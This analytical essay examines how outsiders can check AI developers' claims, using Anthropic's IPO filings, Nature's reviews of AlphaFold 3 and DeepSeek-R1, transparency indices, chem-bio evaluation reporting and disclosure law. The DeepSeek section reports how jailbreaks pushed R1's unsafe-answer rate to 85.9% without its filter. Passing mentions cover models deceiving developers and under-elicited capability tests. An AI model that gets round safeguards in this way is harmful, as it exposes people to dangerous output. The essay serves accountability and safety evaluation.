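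Anthropic revised its account of automated research twice in two weeks. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic told investors in a first amendment on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Three days later, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic told investors in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

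However, it had done so "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the model report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the model report would have had a calmer impression than someone who read only the prospectus.

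Anthropic was much more exact about money than about safety. It gave third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million and attributed an operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. The warnings that Nolan quotes describe how a model could deceive its developers, but not how often Anthropic had caught one doing so or how much its measurements had worsened. There are no standard rules for measuring alignment as there are for calculating revenue.

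### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the registration statement and redacted large parts of the commercial agreements among them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists some of the redacted terms: the prices of groups of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, the units of capacity attached to Amazon's, and several prices at which investments convert into shares. Readers can still see that Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips, and that the debt normally carries 9% interest.

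An SEC rule, Item 601(b)(10)(iv), lets a company black out terms of a material contract if it treats them as private and they are not themselves material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company makes this judgement without prior permission, though SEC staff can demand the full text and an explanation. A company has an obvious reason to hide a supplier's price list from rivals. Outsiders will find it harder to see why Google's revenue targets would be immaterial, because as much as $30 billion of funding can depend on them.

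These redactions are about deals, not about how to train Claude. Anthropic did not have to black out its training methods, because Form S-1 does not require a company to supply them. The form requires a general description of the business, along with its main risks, known trends, finances and important contracts. When a company omits a method that no form requires, there is no redaction to show readers that something is missing.

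### What a prospectus is for

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for presenting harms to other people as possible costs to the company. The risk section makes up about 30% of the 240,000-word filing. The prospectus mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of skills among people who rely on it. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of AI harms with Oxfam, wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

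Mowshowitz criticizes the prospectus's emphasis. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The passive voice matters because a warning about systems that "are allowed" to act with little supervision leaves out who would allow it, which would often be Anthropic itself.

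In its defence, a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti grants this and traces the modern form to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong. A prospectus that catalogued every social effect of AI would be even longer, and the people affected would be unlikely to read it. Model reports and public safety rules are better places for most of that information.

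The defence is weaker for Anthropic than for an ordinary company. Anthropic states on the prospectus cover that it is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors who buy the shares accept that balance and have a financial interest in how Anthropic strikes it. Delaware law requires Anthropic to report to stockholders on these duties at least every two years, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

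### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5, the main US securities anti-fraud rule, applies to private companies such as SSI as well as public ones. It forbids companies from making false statements of material fact, and from omitting a material fact when the omission makes something else they have said misleading. It does not require them to disclose everything an investor would like to know, so they can leave out a good deal.

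The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary ran storage tanks, many of which held a high-sulphur fuel oil that new shipping rules were about to make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss the rules with investors. When it later reported a drop in storage business, its share price fell by about 41%, and the investment firm Moab sued. The court held unanimously that investors can sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if another regulation required the disclosure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

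Suppose a developer told investors that its model had refused 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but left out a second test in which a well-known trick cut refusals to 40%. That would be a half-truth. If the developer had said nothing about cyberattacks, investors would know less, but they would also have a much weaker case under Rule 10b-5.

Anthropic faced a stricter law because it was registering shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a company omits a material fact that the registration form requires, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. A company also takes a risk if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that misuse of its users' data could harm the business without disclosing that the firm Cambridge Analytica had already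 misused some. Anthropic therefore had a good legal reason to replace "may imminently meet" with a statement that it had met the threshold, whether or not that was why it made the change.

Opinions get only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), another case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same logic, a developer that says it believes its model is below a danger threshold implies that it has made some reasonable attempt to check.

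SEC staff also review the registration statement and send comment letters, which the company often answers by amending the filing. The SEC publishes the letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, that means mid-December at the earliest, so investors who bought on the first day could not see what the staff had queried. The review is also not an endorsement. The prospectus's cover states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime.

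A fixed reporting schedule can at least help outsiders judge why information is missing. Anthropic's October filing did not include full third-quarter results, and some observers accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and predicted that the results would appear in an amendment, which they did a week after the first filing. Nobody could have made a similar prediction about SSI's research, because no rule requires SSI to report on it by a particular date.

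### When a vague claim becomes fraud

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Saniger told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. According to the indictment, he claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero, and workers in a call centre in the Philippines were filling in the orders by hand. Prosecutors allege that he hid this from most of Nate's employees as well as from investors, who lost nearly everything when the company ran out of money in 2023.

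Saniger would have faced little risk of prosecution if he had only called Nate innovative and kept its software secret. Courts usually treat praise like "innovative" as puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Prosecutors allege that he made a specific claim about how the product worked at the time, that he knew it was false, and that investors considered it important. Investors could have tested the claim without seeing any code by asking for the records of a few hundred orders and checking who or what had completed each one.

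This gives developers an incentive to be vague. A company that says it takes safety seriously risks almost nothing in court. If it says its monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions, investors learn something useful, but prosecutors can check the claim. SSI's promise to keep safety "ahead" is much closer to the first statement. Anthropic's announcement that it had met a defined threshold is closer to the second, although it is harder to disprove because it relies on expected future models.

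### Whether investors can judge safety, and why they might not try

In principle, a private investor with $1 billion can send experts, request a demonstration and make later payments depend on results. If the Financial Times was right, most of SSI's backers got little of this, perhaps because they could not insist on it when others were willing to invest without it. Anthropic's new shareholders had much more to read, but they could not ask for anything further or examine the models under a confidentiality agreement, as METR had done. They had to combine the prospectus with model reports and other people's evaluations.

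Neither SSI's backers nor Anthropic's shareholders were well placed to judge a safety claim. SSI's backers had a famous scientist's word and, in Nvidia's case, a look at the research. Anthropic's shareholders had a candid list of ways the company might be wrong, including a warning that it might become worse at noticing its errors. That list is a good reason to be less confident, but investors cannot determine from it whether the present safeguards work.

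Investors also have limited reason to find out. In an invented example, an AI company is worth $100 billion. A safety measure would cost it $2 billion and cut by one percentage point the chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $1 trillion of damage to other people. On average, the measure would save shareholders $1 billion, which is less than it costs them, and save everyone else $10 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, and the company cannot pay damages beyond its assets and insurance coverage. Anthropic's warning about insurers therefore matters to people who own no stock.

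The example leaves out some reasons for shareholders to want safety. Smaller accidents bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, all of which cost shareholders money. A pension fund invested across the whole economy would bear part of the $1 trillion loss through its other holdings, and its members would also live through the accident. But safety can also cost shareholders money directly. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without limits beyond the law, which would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic listed the resulting dispute among its risks because customers might delay or avoid buying from it.

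Anthropic's shares sold well despite the warnings in its prospectus. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed to sell about 801 million shares, and existing stockholders another 24 million, at $70 to $78 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day just above $97, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put at 17% over the offer price. That implies an offer price of about $83, above the proposed range. The share price doesn't show whether buyers read the risk section, or whether those who did thought the danger was small or thought it would fall mostly on others.

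A shareholder who concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate could do little except sell. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements protect Anthropic from investor pressure to spend either more or less on safety.

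## Journal reviewers: AlphaFold 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

Investors who cannot check a claim can offer less money or decline to invest. A journal's reviewers advise an editor on whether the evidence supports a paper, and readers assume that someone qualified has checked what the journal publishes. The reviewers of two AI papers in Nature had very different material to check. In 2024 Nature published a paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 even though a reviewer had asked for the program's code and never received it. In 2025 it published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone could already download and run.

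### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the complexes they form with DNA, RNA and ligands (smaller molecules, including many drugs, that attach to proteins). DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, and other scientists had built widely on it. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that uses it to design drugs. Nature published the paper describing AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024.

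Readers got pseudocode instead of code, an outline of an algorithm's steps that a programmer must turn into a working program. They also got a web server limited to non-commercial use and ten predictions a day. Roland Dunbrack, a reviewer from Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, repeatedly asked for the code during the review and did not get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. The biotechnology magazine GEN reported that he warned the editors that publishing without code "would be a mistake", and that they did not show him the revised paper before it came out.

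Dunbrack and nine other scientists wrote a letter of protest. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that DeepMind had disclosed enough for an announcement on a company website but not for a scientific paper. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs soon promised academics the full model within six months, and Isomorphic announced its release on 11 November.

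### What outsiders could test

The server let outsiders check individual predictions. A biologist who had just worked out the structure of a protein bound to DNA could enter both molecules and compare the prediction with the experimental structure. Biologists could do the same with RNA and with any ligand on the server's fixed list. A few such comparisons could reveal a serious weakness, but they could not confirm the average accuracy reported in the paper.

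As its main evidence on ligands, DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 3 put the ligand within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in about 76% of 428 test structures. At DeepMind's initial limit of ten predictions a day, one person would have needed 43 days to repeat the test. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article thought this complaint about access ridiculous, since DeepMind had doubled the limit to 20 and a dozen students could together run about 7,000 predictions a month.

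But extra students could not get around the server's ligand list. The server did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outside researchers could not test how well AlphaFold 3 handled them. Wankowicz and colleagues called its performance on such molecules one of the paper's central claims.

Reviewers could have tested AlphaFold 3's central claim without seeing any code. DeepMind could have given them a private version of the server that accepted any ligand. Or the reviewers could have sent DeepMind some complexes whose structures experimenters had solved but not yet published, and scored the predictions. AlphaFold 2 had passed a test of this kind in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures they have never seen. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, points out that no third party had checked AlphaFold 3 when Nature published the paper. A blind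 test would not have revealed every problem, such as a programming error in DeepMind's own scoring.

The pseudocode was much more useful to rivals than to reviewers, who needed a way to run the model on molecules of their choice. DeepMind withheld that, but it published much of the detail a well-funded competitor needed. Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University set out to do it. In September 2024, two months before DeepMind released its code, the startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which largely followed AlphaFold 3's published design, and reported a score of 77% on the same type of test.

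### Commercial interests or biosecurity

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for limiting access. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its vice presidents, said the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when authors want to withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". Skipper was describing Nature's decisions in general and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous.

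The commercial reason fits the facts better than the biosecurity one. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed any added biosecurity risk. The ligand list blocked the use that mattered most to Isomorphic's business. If the method had been dangerous, it would have made little sense to publish pseudocode that a skilled team could use to rebuild it. DeepMind also released the code six months later, when any danger would have been much the same.

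When DeepMind published AlphaMissense, an earlier model that helps to identify the causes of rare genetic diseases, it released the source code but said it was withholding parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson argues that Nature should have demanded at least as much disclosure for AlphaFold 3.

A reviewer needs to know the real reason for the restrictions because trade secrets and biosecurity risks call for different arrangements. A trade secret is reasonably safe with a reviewer who has promised confidentiality and doesn't work for a competitor, so an editor can insist on private access. With a biosecurity risk, the editor also needs someone who can judge the hazard, and has to consider whether to publish even the pseudocode. The reason also affects how a reviewer should judge the restrictions. Excluding only toxins from a ligand list might be a sensible precaution, but excluding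 every new drug would mostly protect a business.

### Nature's defence

Nature asks authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", but its editors can decide whether authors must release all of it. The journal defended its decision in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024). The editors argued that private companies fund most of the world's research and that much of it never goes through peer review, so journals should work with companies that are willing to submit.

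If Nature had rejected the paper, DeepMind could have announced AlphaFold 3 on its website with no review and perhaps no pseudocode, and other groups might have taken longer to rebuild it. But critics objected to Nature endorsing claims that nobody could check. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University accepted that companies have no obligation to share their code, but called the published paper "an advertisement". AlQuraishi complained of a double standard, because Nature expects academics to provide their code, and feared that this would lower standards across the field.

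Nature also defended only its decision to publish without public code, and did not explain why Dunbrack could not use the full model in confidence. Skipper said that in such cases reviewers receive alternatives such as pseudocode, but pseudocode only helps a reviewer judge whether a design makes sense, not whether the program scored 76%. Journals have other options. Science, for example, later accepted a paper whose sensitive data only vetted readers can obtain.

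### What tests found after the release

In November 2024, anyone could download AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use. Only academics could get its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and only on request, according to a Nature news report excerpted by Human Progress. Even with these limits, researchers could finally try new ligands.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 protein-ligand structures that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models did much worse on structures unlike those in their training data, and the researchers concluded that the models had largely memorised how ligands sit in proteins. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the lining of a protein's binding pocket so that the ligand should no longer have fitted,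 but the models often still placed it there.

These results suggest that the 76% was a poor guide to how AlphaFold 3 would do with unfamiliar drugs, the use the server had blocked. They do not show that the figure was wrong. A reviewer with full access might have noticed the pattern before publication.

Some tests of AlphaFold 3 are still difficult because they require retraining the model. AlQuraishi's group had built a retrainable version of AlphaFold 2. When the researchers trained it only on alpha helices, one common protein shape, it could still roughly predict beta sheets, another. This was direct evidence that the older system could go beyond its training examples. But DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3 covered inference (running the finished model), according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. Repeating the experiment on AlphaFold 3 would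 first require writing or borrowing the training code.

When AlphaFold 3 was published, reviewers could establish that its design was credible and that its results, if correct, were important. Even Stephanie Wankowicz, who led the protest, thought the work was "probably really good science". Reviewers without the program could not confirm the scores or find the cases where they no longer held.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its training data

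The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a preprint, an unreviewed paper. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers instead of showing it worked solutions to copy. Nature published the reviewed paper on 17 September, along with DeepSeek's exchanges with the reviewers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by then, and that it was probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

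Reviewers could run R1 themselves, so the hardest questions were about its training. In response to their comments, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and explained more about its data and safety. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid reasoning style mainly to its own engineering. It had trained the model on first-person examples because users liked that style, and it acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

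The supplement also describes the training data by type. The reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. A separate stage used about 800,000 examples with model answers, almost half of them in mathematics. DeepSeek put the cost of this training at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million it had spent on the base model.

One worry was contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. DeepSeek had deleted training texts that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its answer, including about six million texts in mathematics. It conceded that this method would miss paraphrases, and that tests from before 2024 might therefore be contaminated.

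New problems are a better check for memorised answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and 75% on the 2025 contest, which took place after its training. The drop is less than one question on a 15-question paper. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain most of R1's mathematical ability, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

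### Safety with and without the filter

DeepSeek's safety tests show how much a result can depend on which system the developer tests. On its website, DeepSeek runs R1 behind a filter. If a user's message contains a word on a watch list, another DeepSeek model reviews the conversation and can withdraw the answer. People who download R1 do not get this filter and would have to build their own.

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions on subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's supplement reports these shares of unsafe answers:

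| System | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With the filter, R1 does well mostly because the system refuses 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. The rival models' results include whatever filters their own companies use, so it is fair to compare them with R1 on DeepSeek's website but not with the downloaded model. DeepSeek published the filter's instructions and urges other businesses to build something similar, but a criminal with a copy of R1 would have no reason to add a filter.

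At least one misleading sentence remained in the paper after review. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That is reasonable with the filter on, when 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe, but without the filter 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any system in the comparison. DeepSeek printed both numbers, so readers can correct the sentence themselves. They can also download the model and try to get unsafe answers from it with their own questions.

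DeepSeek wrote the safety test questions itself and used GPT-4o to judge the answers, though it reports that GPT-4o's judgements matched people's more than 95% of the time in a sample. The tests measured whether answers broke content rules, but not how much R1 could actually help someone planning an attack. The article *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* lists limited safety evaluation and poor disclosure of the training data among the R1 paper's faults.

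### Whether R1 copied OpenAI's models

Press reports in January had suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have been a cheap way to acquire their abilities. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. The base model's training data came from web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the data included many answers written by OpenAI's models and posted online by other people. It denied only that it had "intentionally" included such material in the final phase of the base model's training.

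DeepSeek supported its case with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from o1's answers. After DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions solved 7.9%. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

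This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without help from o1, but only indirect evidence about R1, a far larger model with different training data. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be 100% sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek would not have needed them.

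DeepSeek could have helped settle the matter by showing reviewers the training data, but it published only a sample. Some of the data may not be DeepSeek's to share. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it uses public information from the internet and proprietary datasets obtained under contract. It is unclear how this fits with DeepSeek's statement that R1's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books. The licensed data may have consisted of e-books, or gone into a later training stage or a different model.

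Peer review gave readers good grounds to believe that DeepSeek's method works and that R1 can solve problems it has never seen. Readers still had to take DeepSeek's word about copying, because running a model shows what it does but not where it learned to do it. To check, reviewers would have needed the training data and the records of how DeepSeek used it, which the company could have shown them in confidence.

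## Public safety reports and the rules on redacting them

DeepSeek revised its paper on R1 because Nature's reviewers asked for changes. But developers make most of their safety claims in model reports. They often write these reports to meet a release date, and no journal editor can reject them.

### From the GPT-4 report to the Transparency Index

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report of about 100 pages. *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and discusses its risks. It omits the model's size and architecture, and the hardware, computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI, which had published GPT-3's size and training data mix three years earlier, attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition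 was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to matter more later.

OpenAI announced those omissions but was less open about its tests. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content, but it did not publish the full set of requests, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. Publishing the full set would not have given a rival enough information to build GPT-4.

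The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure across the industry since 2023, using 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

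Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points. In 2024 every company in the index wrote a report for it, often disclosing facts for the first time. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to write one. But some companies also disclosed less. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its training computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

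In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies disclosed least about their training data, earning 15% of the available points for describing its size and make-up. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI had felt the need to explain that omission in 2023, but by 2025 it was common.

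Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, but none made that evidence reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

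Wan and colleagues suggest commercial and legal explanations. High capability scores help sell a model, while disclosing its risks may invite lawsuits, and copyright cases discourage companies from discussing their data. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more. But IBM put the total cost of its small Granite model at $10 million, and competitors probably have less to gain from learning how to build it than from learning how to build a leading model.

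Security concerns explain less of what companies withhold than one might expect. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, which sounds like the most sensitive subject. The eight included Anthropic and Google, even though both cite security when they withhold other information.

### Separating dangerous content from facts about method

Tests for chemical and biological weapons are a harder case, because the questions and answers may help an attacker. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard of 28 criteria for describing such tests in model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly.

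Most of the criteria cover facts that would not help an attacker. A report should state how many questions the test had, whether they were multiple-choice, who wrote the answer key and how often the graders agreed. It should also identify the model version, say whether its safeguards were on, and give human experts' scores for comparison.

STREAM treats some information as hazardous, including detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon, completing critical steps of an attack or working with particular pathogens. A developer can leave out this material without losing points if it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer must confirm this in the model report and include the body's statement about what it saw.

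McCaslin and colleagues include a redacted sample question to show how to separate the two kinds of information. They black out the pathogen, the trait and every laboratory step, but leave in the type of task, the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty, which is close to the middle of the test. Readers can therefore tell that the test requires a long technical plan and not just recall of facts, while an attacker learns almost nothing.

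STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests. A developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test, and a high score does not mean that the model is safe.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025, all of which predate it. They chose OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these reports were among the most detailed available. Two analysts usually scored each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and the researchers then invited each company's safety team to object. The number of criteria that applied varied from test to test:

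| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-described test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-described tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies often omitted different things. A report that combined the best practice of all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight fully. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score some items differently.

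Every report failed the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. A company could meet the first with a redacted sample. Disclosing the second is riskier, because a good technique for getting the most out of a model has commercial value and might help attackers. The third reveals no technique, though a company may not have decided in advance which results would change its conclusion.

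Small details of method can change what a score means. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this advice because SecureBio had not yet published it, but readers who saw only the 59% scores would have missed a real improvement.

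### A safety claim that the results did not support

The o3 report also contains a claim about biological weapons that does not follow from its evidence. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That ability would have put o3 above the company's high-risk threshold, so OpenAI was claiming that o3 remained below it.

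*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, compares this claim with the published results. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI thought the test was almost too easy to be useful. It matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three.

A low score on an easy test can rule out a dangerous ability. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about laboratory work, it probably cannot guide a novice through that work. A high score does not prove that the model has the ability, since the real task may be much harder than the test, but it cannot support a claim that the ability is absent either. To conclude that o3 was below the threshold, OpenAI needed evidence that o3 could not do something important, and these four tests provided none.

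OpenAI may have had such evidence. It might have reasoned, for example, that novices fail mainly because they lack practical skill, which written advice cannot replace. That is plausible, but it would make the four tests nearly irrelevant to the conclusion. OpenAI would then have needed to explain what it relied on instead, which it could have done in a paragraph without naming any pathogens.

DeepMind's report had a similar gap. DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks in making such weapons, and gave results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the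 test.

Weak testing can also make a low score misleading. Meta once used its own tests to rule out dangerous hacking abilities in one of its models. When other researchers repeated the tests with better techniques for getting the model to perform, its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence had not supported it. According to the critique, such examples were chosen for effect because companies publish too little for anyone to survey the problem systematically.

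Later reports fixed part of this problem. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as high-risk in biology as a precaution and turned on stronger safeguards, though it said it had no definitive proof of the danger. Anthropic had already done much the same for Claude Opus 4. A company that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to prove that the model is too weak to help someone cause biological harm, but it must still show that its safeguards work. The Transparency Index found few companies publishing evidence of that.

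Similar gaps persisted into 2026. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex discusses how to stop the model destroying data, but does not clearly test whether it stays within the authority its user gave it or pauses for approval when it should. Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were much fuller and came with outside evaluations, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety results, which depended substantially on Anthropic's internal methods.

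### What the law lets developers remove

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally. With each new frontier model, these developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and whether third-party evaluators took part.

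A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The act also permits redactions that another law requires. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under that duty, a developer might write only "Redacted for public safety", which tells readers very little. A note modelled on STREAM might give the same reason but add that the developer had removed two pathogen names and 600 words of laboratory steps from a sample answer, and that a government institute had read the original. Those details would help readers judge whether the missing passage matters to the conclusion.

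SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break this rule if it used a redaction to hide a failed test and then called its model safe. It probably would not break the rule by drawing a weak conclusion from results it published in full.

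The European Union asks developers for more information, but most of it goes to a regulator. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety report for each model that poses a systemic risk. The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is close to the statement that Reed and colleagues could not find in any of the three public reports. The developer must also supply random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

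The public gets only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. Chan adds that the reporting duty probably does not extend to model behaviour unrelated to the systemic risks the developer has identified.

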